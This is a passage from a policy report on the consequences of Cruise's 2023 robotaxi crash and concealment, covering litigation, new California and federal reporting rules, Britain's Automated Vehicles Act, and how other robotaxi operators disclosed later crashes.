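Kumar dismissed GM and its officers from the case on 11 February 2026. She had originally let the claims about commercial readiness proceed against them because the defendants had not challenged those claims in time. GM asked her to reconsider, pointing out that the investors had agreed to sue each defendant only over its own statements. According to Paul, Weiss' *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), a notice from GM's lawyers, she agreed that she had erred. Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026) reported that GM and its officers had not made the statements at issue.

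After the dismissal, the case continued against Cruise, Vogt, West and Ammann. In late May 2026 the investors asked Kumar to let them sue as a class, and Cruise opposed the request. If the investors win and GM pays on Cruise's behalf, GM's current shareholders will be compensating earlier ones.

*3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (Law360, 2025) compares the Cruise case with other investor suits over AI. In all nine early rulings it covers, judges dismissed at least some of the claims, often for lack of specific facts. A California judge dismissed claims about Tesla's self-driving software partly because the investors had not identified documents that showed Elon Musk the software fell short. The Cruise investors did better because they described safety databases and monthly reports that Vogt and West had allegedly seen. This creates an awkward incentive, because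 a company that tracks its safety problems carefully also creates evidence against itself.

### How did Uber fare after its fatal crash?

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated driving system detected her more than five seconds before the impact but did not correctly predict her path. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot impose fines, blamed Vasquez's inattention and criticized Uber's weak safety oversight.

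Uber stopped its tests, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. Within two weeks, the company settled with members of Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum. A prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

Uber was back on public roads in Pittsburgh nine months after the death, but with safety drivers. Cruise never returned to driverless service after an injury, though it had human-driven cars on the road after six months and was testing with safety drivers again within about a year. Uber had also never run a commercial driverless service that it could lose. These facts narrow the difference between the two cases, so it is only weak evidence that Cruise suffered more because it had been less open.

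Uber and GM both eventually gave up developing robotaxis. In December 2020, 33 months after its own crash, Uber announced that it would hand its self-driving unit to Aurora and invest $400 million in Aurora. GM made its decision on Cruise 14 months after the October 2023 crash. Uber's unit was also losing a great deal of money, so its sale is further evidence that a carmaker or taxi company may leave this business without a disclosure scandal.

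The only person convicted of a crime in Uber's case was the safety driver, who had the least say in the system's design. Cruise had nobody in the car to blame, and prosecutors charged the company instead.

### Did the punishment fit the failure?

Cruise lost its service, its leaders and half its share value, and a larger fine would have added little. This supports relying on permits and markets to discipline companies after a scandal, but it is weaker evidence that they deter companies from taking risks beforehand. Cruise faced no penalty for the software fault for two years because nobody outside the company knew about it.

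GM's possible losses were also limited to what it had put into Cruise and whatever it owed others, while its possible gain was a $50 billion business. Pedestrians bore some of the risk but would receive none of that gain. The threat of bankruptcy or closure cannot fully correct this imbalance, because a company that is already likely to fail has little more to lose by taking chances.

Such severe consequences might instead teach companies to hide their mistakes. Cruise's staff clearly felt under attack, and the table above shows that fear of losing a permit can make concealment look attractive. But Cruise could expect some restraint from the DMV, which had not suspended its permits after the fire-truck collision in August 2023, which Cruise promptly described in public. The dragging was more alarming, and Cruise might have lost its permits for a time even if it had been honest, but it would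 have had a much better chance of getting them back.

The overall severity of penalties matters less than how much worse a dishonest company fares than an honest one. If a company would lose everything either way, even a huge penalty gives it no reason to speak up.

The fines punished dishonesty rather than danger. Regulators depend on companies for most of their information, so they have good reason to punish omissions even when nobody is hurt. But a company that had built the same car and reported the dragging at once would have paid none of these fines. The DMV's suspension and the recall did respond to the danger, but only the settlement required payment for the harm, and only after the car had injured someone who could make a claim.

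## Which rules for driverless cars changed afterwards?

After the crash, California gave its DMV the power to receive crash reports on commercial driverless cars, demand video and other information, and restrict a fleet without suspending the company's permit. NHTSA kept its reporting order but gave companies more time to report. None of these changes would have prevented the Cruise car from moving again after it first stopped.

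| Rule or bill | Main change | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 1777 (2024) | Police notices to companies; quick contact with emergency crews | In force since July 2026 |
| California SB 915 (2024) | City control over driverless services | Failed |
| DMV regulations (April 2026) | Crash reports, demands for information, partial restrictions | In force, with some parts phased in |
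| Standing General Order, third amendment (April 2025) | Five days to report a serious crash instead of one | In force since June 2025 |
| SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 | Federal safety standards for automated driving | Introduced in Congress; not known to have passed |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Specific crimes of giving false safety information or withholding it | Enacted; full scheme planned for 2027 |

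### Police notices and emergency crews

California's governor approved AB 1777 on 27 September 2024. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) names Phil Ting, who represented part of San Francisco, as its author. The bill's contents match the city's complaints of summer 2023 much more closely than they do the dragging. The DMV worked out the details in its own regulations, whose emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026).

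A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company. The company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent.

The notice carries no fine. While the bill was before the legislature, the Judicial Council of California (2024), which sets policy for the state's courts, warned that traffic penalties are designed for individuals and that courts might penalize a company for failing to appear when it had not yet received the notice. Sending notices to the DMV avoids that problem but leaves the consequences vague, as critics quoted by Land Line pointed out. Under the DMV's regulations, a notice can lead to a demand for information, and a company that ignores the demand can lose its permit.

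A notice would probably have changed little on 2 October 2023. To issue one, an officer must allege that the car committed a traffic violation, and the recording that police saw ended before the car began to pull over.

The rules for emergencies are stricter. Companies must answer a dedicated phone line within 30 seconds, and someone near the car must be able to reach remote staff just as quickly through a voice link. Those staff must be able to immobilize the car or move it as officials direct. Officials can also declare an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. That rule would have helped on 26 July 2023, when it took 30 minutes to direct a Cruise car out of a fire scene.

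The new rules are about answering emergency officials rather than calling them. They would have made less difference to the woman under the car, because rescuers did reach Cruise's remote assistance. Cruise itself seems not to have called 911.

The DMV's first draft required a signal on the outside of the car to show whether the automated driving system was on and whether the car would remain stopped. The DMV removed this requirement after the industry objected. San Francisco's transportation agency, the SFMTA, complained that the removal increased the danger to emergency crews, but the adopted rules require an indicator only inside the cabin. The city had the better argument, because firefighters working beside or under a car need to know that it will not move, and a voice link may fail when the network is overloaded, as Cruise's network was in North Beach.

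### Could San Francisco have stopped the cars?

State senator Dave Cortese's SB 915 would have let cities regulate driverless services. Companies objected that they would face different rules in every city, a serious problem for cars that cross city limits several times a day. The Senate passed the bill in 2024, but it died in the Assembly.

Of the failed proposals, SB 915 might have made the most difference on 3 October. The city officials who noticed the dragging that afternoon had no power over the cars, and the DMV, which had the power, did not yet have the full video. Under SB 915, San Francisco might have been able to halt the service that evening if it had already passed an ordinance allowing this. But cities could also have used such powers to keep out cars that were safer than human drivers.

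A simpler remedy would be to require cities and state regulators to share what they learn about a serious crash the same day. The DMV can now act on a credible report from another agency, but other agencies don't have to send one.

Another 2024 bill, AB 3061, would have required companies to report collisions, disengagements and traffic violations to the DMV. It would also have required the DMV to publish the data starting in 2028, according to AGORA's *California AB 3061*. The bill did not become law, but the DMV adopted some similar reporting rules two years later.

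### What must a company now tell the DMV?

The DMV adopted its new regulations on 28 April 2026, after three rounds of public comment that began in April 2025, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026). The revision addressed problems like Cruise's, but it also opened California's roads to heavy driverless trucks, which the DMV had begun to discuss before the crash. According to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026), Aurora, a driverless truck company, welcomed the new rules, while Waymo said it was still reviewing them.

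The most important change for a case like Cruise's was to close the gap in crash reporting under deployment permits. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* now requires a company to give the department the full report it sends to NHTSA, by the same deadline.

If this rule had applied in 2023, the DMV would have received a copy of Cruise's first report to NHTSA, which left out the dragging. The department would not have learned about the pullover maneuver from the report, but it could later have cited the written omission, because "incorrect or misleading information" in any submission is now a ground for suspension. It would not have had to rely on a disputed account of how much of a video its officials had seen.

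The DMV can also send a company a "preliminary information notice" after an incident. The company must provide everything the notice requests, which can include video, a description of the incident and its causes, and the steps taken to prevent another. After a death or serious injury, the DMV can set a short deadline. If this rule had been in force in October 2023, the DMV could have sent Cruise a notice on the morning of 3 October asking for a full account of what the car did before and after the impact. Cruise's staff would then have had to describe the dragging in writing or leave it out of their answer to a direct question.

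This is probably the strongest of the new powers, but it depends on the DMV using it, and except in urgent cases, companies need only make a "good faith effort" to answer within a reasonable time. The regulations still require cars to store sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision, but set no equivalent minimum for the time after it. In this crash, the required recording could have ended before the car began to drag the woman, though Cruise happened to keep the later footage. Requiring companies to save the next few minutes as well would cost little and would cover the period in which the car did the most avoidable harm.

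Companies must also report quarterly how many miles each car has driven and how often cars have become stuck in a traffic lane and needed a person to retrieve or drive them. These reports will give the DMV the kind of mileage data that Teoh and colleagues lacked for Cruise, and the counts of stuck cars that San Francisco could not obtain.

### Partial restrictions

In August 2023 the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. The DMV can now order such a cut, limit a company's area or hours, or require a person in each car. It explained in its *Notice of Proposed Action* (2025) that some incidents call for action short of a full suspension.

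That explanation does not depend on Cruise. Before 2025, the California Assembly Transportation Committee had already described similar restrictions in its analysis of AB 1777. In a later paper, the committee does discuss Cruise, and presents the August fleet cut as an alternative to removing the company from the road. It also wrongly states that the DMV revoked, rather than suspended, Cruise's permit after the October crash.

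On 3 October, the most useful restriction would have been requiring a safety driver in every car. Passengers would have kept the service, and a person could have stopped a car from pulling over after a collision. The DMV could also have justified this more easily at short notice than a complete shutdown, since it did not yet know what was wrong with the software.

Partial restrictions may also make companies more honest, because the DMV can now respond to a reported fault without ending the whole service. However, the regulations do not guarantee lighter treatment for a company that reports a fault.

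California's DMV can still restrict or suspend a permit immediately, but for dangerous driving it must now find an "imminent hazard". Its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this as a "substantial likelihood" that a severe injury may occur, or become worse, before an investigation is finished. The part about an injury becoming worse fits the dragging well, though the definition doesn't mention any company or crash.

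Whether the Cruise fault would have met this definition is less clear. Cruise estimated that a similar collision could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Suppose its fleet had driven one million miles during the investigation. The chance of at least one more such collision would have been

1 − e^(−1/10) ≈ 9.5 percent at the higher rate

1 − e^(−1/100) ≈ 1 percent at the lower rate

A company could argue that neither figure amounts to a substantial likelihood. The DMV could reply that it did not have to accept the company's estimate, and that the injury would be very serious. It could avoid this argument if the company had misrepresented safety information, which is still a separate ground for immediate suspension. The DMV would again have had that ground against Cruise, but it might find it harder to immediately suspend an honest company with the same fault.

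### Remote staff and the plan for a crash

Remote assistants must now be able to stop a car in its path and keep it there. They need a driver's license and training, which must cover when to pass a problem to someone more senior. These requirements are sensible, but they would not have prevented the dragging, because Cruise's remote assistance connected too late.

In its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), the DMV cited its experience regulating driverless cars and planned to issue individual permits to remote drivers, who steer or brake the car from a distance, and to remote assistants. The SFMTA supported this and wanted both groups to be available to police investigating a crash. However, it doubted that a remote driver was comparable to a test driver in the car. The adopted rules require individual permits only for remote drivers. Remote assistants must obey police commands during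 a traffic stop, but their section of the rules does not require them to answer questions about a crash.

That requirement would have been valuable in 2023, because an investigator who interviewed Cruise's remote operators on the first night might have discovered the dragging before any briefing.

Companies must also give the DMV a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that their cars do not pose an unreasonable risk. The safety case must cover how the company will respond to a crash, share information with officials and test its plans, for example through rehearsals. Cruise's staff reportedly abandoned the written plan they had, and a realistic rehearsal might have shown beforehand that it was unworkable.

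The regulations contain much less about what a car should do after hitting someone. They now define a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash, which does not rule out stopping on top of a person. They also require companies to describe how a car will stop safely after a system failure, including by moving away from traffic where practicable. This provision covers failures rather than collisions, but it favors the kind of maneuver the Cruise car attempted after the crash.

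The quarterly reports could add to the pressure on companies to make their cars move rather than stay put, because the reports count cars that get stuck in a lane but not cars that move when they should stay still. The DMV could balance this by also collecting data on every movement a car makes by itself after a collision.

### The CPUC's reports

The CPUC expanded its own data reporting for driverless services in November 2024 and opened a new rulemaking on them in August 2025. The DMV's new rules may matter just as much to the CPUC, because it should now also receive reports of crashes under deployment permits, as long as it keeps its 2020 requirement that companies send it every report the DMV's regulations require.

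Requiring companies to report crash details would be more reliable than asking about them at a meeting. According to a sworn declaration by CPUC staff, a staff member asked Jose Alvarado on 18 October 2023 whether there was any more relevant information about the crash, and he said that Cruise would provide a video but did not mention the pullover maneuver.

### What changed in federal crash reports?

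NHTSA amended its Standing General Order in April 2025, 18 months after the crash. The order kept its basic structure, although some observers had expected the new administration to repeal it, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). NHTSA said it wanted to keep the safety benefits of reporting while reducing "unnecessary burdens". The order does not mention Cruise, and most of the changes make reporting easier.

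NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days to report a serious crash. Any crash in which a vehicle strikes a pedestrian counts as serious, however slight the injury. If a company later learns something materially new, it must update the report by the 15th of the following month.

For less serious crashes, a company must file a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, it must still report a crash if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck something. For example, a company need not report $600 of damage caused by another driver scraping a stopped robotaxi, but it must report the same damage if the robotaxi hits a parked car. The exemption keeps many trivial crashes out of the reports, so researchers cannot fairly compare crash counts from before and after June 2025.

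Under this order, Cruise's first report would have been due on Saturday, 7 October 2023, instead of the day after the crash. The later deadline would have given the paralegal who filed the report four more days to learn of the dragging. *Forbes* published the allegation on 6 October, so Cruise would also have found it much harder to leave the dragging out. But some of the people who reviewed the first draft already knew about it, and lack of time was not why they kept silent.

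With the longer deadline, NHTSA may learn of a dangerous fault later. A better rule would require a short notice within a day and a full account within five days. California now has the same weakness, because the DMV tied its deadline to NHTSA's. California's requirements may also weaken if NHTSA relaxes its order again, although if NHTSA repeals the order, reports to California will continue under the 2025 version.

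To protect trade secrets, companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items from the public: the version of the automated driving system, whether the car was operating in its intended conditions, and the written narrative. They must mark the confidential parts of the narrative and justify the request, and NHTSA still sees the whole text. The narrative is where a reader would learn that a car had dragged someone, so Cruise could have told the agency about the dragging while trying to keep it out of the published report.

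The order allows civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a limit of about $139 million for a related series. The daily amount matters more than the limit in a case like this one. Cruise's first report was incomplete for about 30 days and its ten-day report for about 20. Counting each report as one violation gives

50 × $27,874 ≈ $1.4 million

This is close to the $1.5 million that Cruise paid. Counted this way, the penalty would approach $139 million only after about 5,000 days of violations.

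Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) objected that the amendment did little about crashes that companies fail to report. NHTSA has considered replacing the order with a permanent rule that could require companies to report fleet sizes and mileage, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*. The amended order is still in force and runs until April 2028.

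### Federal standards for how the cars drive

The amended order was part of a new federal framework for automated vehicles. Another early step let vehicles made in the United States into a program that exempts automated cars from certain safety standards (Mayer Brown, 2025). NHTSA has since proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in cars that no human will drive.

The agency is also planning its first standards for how driverless cars behave. It first wants to identify the skills such a car needs and tests to measure them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Recent problems with Waymo's cars at construction sites and around school buses prompted much of the concern, so the planned standards are not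 mainly a response to Cruise.

These standards could do more to prevent another dragging than any of the reporting rules. NHTSA could, for example, require a car to hit a dummy on a test track and then stay still with the dummy underneath. Nothing published so far shows that it plans such a test. Testers would need to vary the dummy's position, because a company might tune its software to the exact positions used.

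In July 2026 NHTSA told companies to stop their cars from interfering with emergency crews. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes the agency's warning that a car that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public". San Francisco had been complaining about this interference since before the crash.

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would set federal safety standards, strengthen NHTSA's powers and speed up deployment. It was still a proposal in Congress when CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* (2026) described it.

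### Britain's crime of withholding safety information

American prosecutors charged Cruise under a general law against false records in federal investigations. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, makes it a specific offense for companies in its automated driving scheme to give the government false or misleading safety information, or to withhold information they had to provide. A manager nominated by the company to answer for such information can also be liable.

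The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform in Britain, had recommended these offenses in January 2022, well before the Cruise crash.

The British approach fits Cruise's conduct better in one respect. The American charge depended on Cruise's intentions, whereas a British case would depend mainly on whether Cruise failed to provide information it had a duty to provide. A company can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care, but Cruise would have struggled to do so because more than 100 employees had access to the evidence and a paralegal filed the report with little supervision.

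There is also a more serious offense, with a maximum sentence of 14 years in prison, if the kind of danger the company concealed kills or seriously injures someone. It would not have applied to the woman in San Francisco, because the car dragged her before Cruise misled anyone. But Cruise kept its driverless cars on the road for about three more weeks. If another car had dragged someone in that time, Cruise's managers might have faced prison under a law like Britain's. Unlike a fine on the company, that risk gives managers a personal reason to speak up on the first day.

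The British offenses remain untested. They cannot apply to anyone until the government authorizes companies under the full scheme, which it planned in 2025 to have working in the second half of 2027.

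## Have later robotaxi crashes been handled differently?

Waymo and Zoox have told US regulators about later crashes sooner and more fully than Cruise did in 2023. Tesla, however, kept its descriptions of crashes from the public until May 2026, and Hello, a Chinese operator, issued no statement in the first five days after one of its cars hit two pedestrians.

| Crash | What the company disclosed | Company video made public | Fleet pause | Recall | Official response |
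|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox, San Francisco, 8 May 2025 | Told NHTSA the next day | None known | 13 days | After 14 days | Meetings with NHTSA |
| Tesla, Austin, July 2025 | Kept the description confidential until May 2026 | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| Hello, Zhuzhou, 6 December 2025 | No statement in the first five days | None known | Yes, still in force at last report | None known | Suspension, police tests |
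| Waymo, Santa Monica, 23 January 2026 | Told NHTSA the same day, and the public within days | None known | None known | None known | Two federal investigations |
| Waymo, Dallas, 7 August 2026 | Statement the next day; speeds and distances within four days | None known | None known | None known | Police found nobody at fault |

### A pedestrian thrown into a Waymo's lane

The Dallas crash began much like Cruise's. A man stepped into the street at night, and an SUV hit him from behind and threw him about 30 feet into the lane of an empty Waymo car. He died in hospital. *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo* (Ardary, 2026) was published online the next morning.

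Waymo said its car was moving at about 24 mph when it detected the man 150 feet ahead, on the opposite side of the road. The car began to slow in case he crossed into its lane. It had slowed to about 5 mph when he hit its left rear side, as Alvarez reported in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (2026).

Koopman had criticized Cruise's car for speeding up while a pedestrian was in the road. Waymo's car slowed down instead, which shortens the distance needed to stop. Hard braking at 0.8 g stops a car in about one foot from 5 mph, compared with 14 feet from the speed Cruise's car was going when the woman landed.

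The man also hit the side of the car, near a rear wheel. Cruise's software allowed a car to look for a place to pull over after a side impact, which could have been dangerous here. Waymo said its car stopped immediately. Cruise had told reporters the same thing in 2023, but Waymo's account is easier to trust because the company gave its data to the police and a security camera recorded at least part of the event.

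Brad Templeton, a commentator on automated driving whom Alvarez cites, thinks the similarities to Cruise largely end with the first collision, and Alvarez credits Waymo with being forthcoming. But the facts Waymo released favored it. Two weeks earlier in Los Angeles, Waymo had also promptly explained that another car hit a pedestrian before swerving into its robotaxi, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). Cruise was equally quick to tell reporters about the Nissan. A crash in which a company's own car may have done something wrong is a better test of its openness.

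### A child near a school

In Santa Monica, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the street from behind a large SUV during the morning school drop-off. She had minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). A remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb.

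That is close to what Koopman recommended after the Cruise crash, because the car waited and a person was involved before it moved.

Waymo contacted NHTSA on the day of the crash and filed its written report on 28 January, the last of the five days allowed. NHTSA opened an investigation that same day, covering an estimated 3,067 cars. The agency is examining whether the car was cautious enough near a school and what Waymo did after the impact. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB is known to have reached a conclusion.

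In Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the company wrote that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. By its own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed:

(6/14)² ≈ 0.18

If the model is right, the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy. The Robot Report pointed out that this comparison was hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

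The comparison also seems to assume that the human driver would have approached at the same speed. A careful driver might have gone more slowly past a school at drop-off time. The limit was 25 mph where the car hit her, but a 15 mph zone ended about 40 feet earlier. A car moving at 17 mph covers that distance in 1.6 seconds, so investigators have good reason to check how fast it was going in the 15 mph zone. Waymo told the public about the crash quickly, but its post does not mention the school, which was the circumstance that mattered most to NHTSA.

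### A car that drove away from a fallen rider

The May 2025 crash in which a Zoox robotaxi drove off while a fallen scooter rider was beside it is a better test, because the company had to report a mistake its car made after a collision. Zoox paused all its driverless cars, told NHTSA the next day and offered to discuss the crash by phone. It updated the software on 21 May and filed a recall on 22 May. After its own crash, Cruise kept its driverless cars running for about three weeks and filed its recall after a month.

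Zoox also described the car's movement after the crash in its written report, a copy of which appears in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The car "started to move and completed the right turn", then stopped a short distance down the next street. Cruise's report had left out its car's movement after the crash. The available copy of Zoox's report is a revised version, but Zoox wrote that the revision only corrected an entry about the location.

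The recall report was less specific, stating only that the car had started to move. heise's *Amazon subsidiary Zoox* reports that Zoox said it had also given regulators video of the crash. The company is not known to have published any.

Zoox had less to lose than Cruise. The rider had a chipped tooth and jaw pain and declined medical attention. Zoox's driverless cars were still test vehicles, and pausing a small test fleet for 13 days costs far less than stopping a commercial service in several cities.

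Zoox was much slower to recall its cars for braking too hard. It reported crashes involving this problem to NHTSA in April 2024 and said it offered to discuss one of them with the agency at the time, but it did not file the recall until March 2025, while NHTSA was investigating. Zoox may have taken longer because excessive braking is harder to define as a defect than driving away from someone on the ground.

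### A person trapped under a car in China

The physical outcome of a crash in Zhuzhou, Hunan province, was closer to that of the Cruise crash. A Hello robotaxi hit two people near a crosswalk, and one was left under the car until police and bystanders lifted it. Both victims went to intensive care, as Ngo reported in *China’s first major robotaxi crash leaves two pedestrians in intensive care* (2025). Hello was better known for shared bicycles and, according to The Wire China, was only weeks into its trial in the city.

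The public learned about the crash from bystanders' videos. Five days later, Hello had not issued a statement and local authorities had not published a report, according to Yicai's *Robotaxi of Ant-Backed Hellobike Hits Two Pedestrians in China's Zhuzhou*. Hello's customer service had told a news agency that operations had stopped and the company was cooperating with investigators.

The authorities suspended the service, which was still suspended when the AI Incident Database last described the case. Police collected evidence from the company and ordered technical tests of the car. There is no public technical account of whether the car kept moving with the person underneath, so it is impossible to tell whether its software made the same kind of mistake as Cruise's.

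The crash also revived fears of tighter regulation in China's robotaxi industry, according to Caixin's *Robotaxi Crash in Hunan Stokes Fears of Regulatory Backlash* (2025). Those fears give companies a reason both to prevent such crashes and to say little about them.

### What do companies keep confidential?

Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the written narratives of its robotaxi crashes from the public, claiming they contained confidential business information. Fortune (2026) noted that Tesla could therefore report a crash without telling the public how it happened.

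Electrek reported that Tesla filed new versions of its older reports in May 2026 and made all 17 narratives public. In one of them, reproduced by Platform Aeronaut, Tesla wrote that the update made no "material changes to the factual record".

The public learned from the narratives that a remote driver was controlling the car in at least two of the crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In July 2025, a Tesla in Austin would not move forward, so the safety monitor (Tesla's term for a safety driver) asked for help. The remote driver sped up, steered left and drove over a curb into a metal fence, Samaa TV reported. The safety monitor had minor injuries, according to Particle.news' *Unredacted NHTSA Reports Show Tesla Robotaxi Crashes Under Remote Control*.

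Electrek had argued that without the narratives, nobody could tell whether another driver had bumped a Tesla or its automated driving system had failed seriously. The published reports support this criticism. EVwire reported that most of the crashes happened at very low speeds and none caused major injuries. Withholding the narratives therefore also hid facts that would have helped Tesla.

Tesla's rivals have published detailed crash narratives, even though a narrative could reveal something useful to a competitor, such as how the software reacts in an unusual situation. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report on a July 2026 crash in Miami Beach. The report describes the movements of the robotaxi, another car and a cyclist, and masks only the day and the streets. The public version of Zoox's report on the scooter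 crash masks the streets and withholds one phrase, just before the mention of the rider's injuries, as possible business information.

Masking a crash's location conceals little in California, because companies also file crash reports with the state. Zoox, for example, gave the state the exact date and intersection of a crash in April 2025.

Tesla's newer crash narratives are public but can be very short. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* contains a three-sentence one from September 2026. According to it, the car was carrying two riders when it hit a pothole at about 29 mph near a work zone, and one rider reported seeking medical care. It has no information on whether the system detected the pothole or tried to slow down.

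Keeping a crash narrative from the public differs from what Cruise did, because NHTSA still receives the full text. But outsiders can't check whether the regulator has understood the crash or missed something. In Cruise's case, a city official and a news outlet disclosed the dragging before the company did.

### Failures that other people reported

Waymo's record is weaker on traffic violations that involved no collision. The Austin school district reported repeated cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, according to the NTSB. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 and said it had installed the fix in all affected cars by 17 November. But most of the incidents reported to NHTSA happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. In November 2026 the agency began investigating whether the recall had worked in 2,895 vehicles, according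 to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Waymo's problem with freeway construction zones also returned. The company had already recalled thousands of cars over it, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department said three of the cars had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic.

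Waymo filed two more recalls within days. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, Waymo called them standard steps and reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem. The recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

The DMV treated Waymo more leniently than Cruise. It closed one type of road to Waymo's cars, whereas it had stopped Cruise's driverless service. The restriction was proportionate to a fault on freeways. It is not clear evidence that the DMV rewards honesty, because Waymo's cars had not injured anyone in these incidents and the department now has formal powers to impose partial restrictions.

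### Did companies learn this from Cruise?

The evidence supports a limited version of the claim that Cruise's fate taught companies to disclose. After Cruise, a US robotaxi company would be foolish to leave a car's movement after a crash out of a federal report, and Zoox included it. An NBC 6 article on Zoox's recall mentioned Cruise's exit from the business, so the comparison was obvious at the time.

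The industry as a whole did not become open with the public. Tesla started its robotaxi service six months after GM stopped funding Cruise's, so it knew what had happened to Cruise, but it withheld its crash narratives for most of a year. Neither Waymo's post about the Santa Monica crash nor Zoox's recall report mentions Cruise as a reason for disclosure.

Some of the openness also predates the October 2023 crash. Cruise itself published an account of its earlier fire-truck collision the day after it happened. Showing that Cruise's fate changed other companies would require comparing how each of them handled similar crashes before and after the October crash and its consequences. That would be difficult for Tesla and Hello, which had no robotaxi service in 2023.

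Federal rules are another explanation. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* attributes companies' thorough reporting partly to the business risk of breaking NHTSA's 2021 reporting order. The penalties against Cruise made that risk more credible, but the duty to report already existed.

Regulators can also reward cooperation. NHTSA closed an investigation of Waymo in 2025, citing the company's recalls, data analysis and transparent communication, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. None of the incidents in that investigation had caused a reported injury, so the case is weak evidence of how NHTSA would treat an honest company after a severe crash.

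Companies also have less chance of keeping a crash quiet. The Santa Monica crash happened near other children and a crossing guard, and a school camera recorded it. Austin's online dashboard of incidents involving automated cars listed 31 for 2026 when the Dallas Observer (2026) described it. In October 2026 NHTSA began reviewing a petition that alleged Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones and included three links to videos. The agency had not yet decided whether the petition had merit.

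Successful concealment would leave no trace in any of this evidence. A company today would have trouble hiding that its car hit someone, but it might still leave out a few seconds of what the car did next. Suppose companies hide something important in 20 percent of serious crashes, and outsiders discover one in ten of those cases. Then 98 percent of crashes would look honestly reported, and three in a row would do so with a probability of

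0.98³ ≈ 94 percent

These rates are invented, but they show why three apparently honest accounts from Waymo and Zoox can't rule out frequent concealment.

Reporting rules can also leave gaps when a company follows them. When NHTSA investigated hard braking by Zoox vehicles, it found that the braking had contributed to four collisions with people such as cyclists and motorcyclists, three of which caused injuries. The federal order did not require Zoox to report one of the four, so the public crash reports alone would not have given a complete count.
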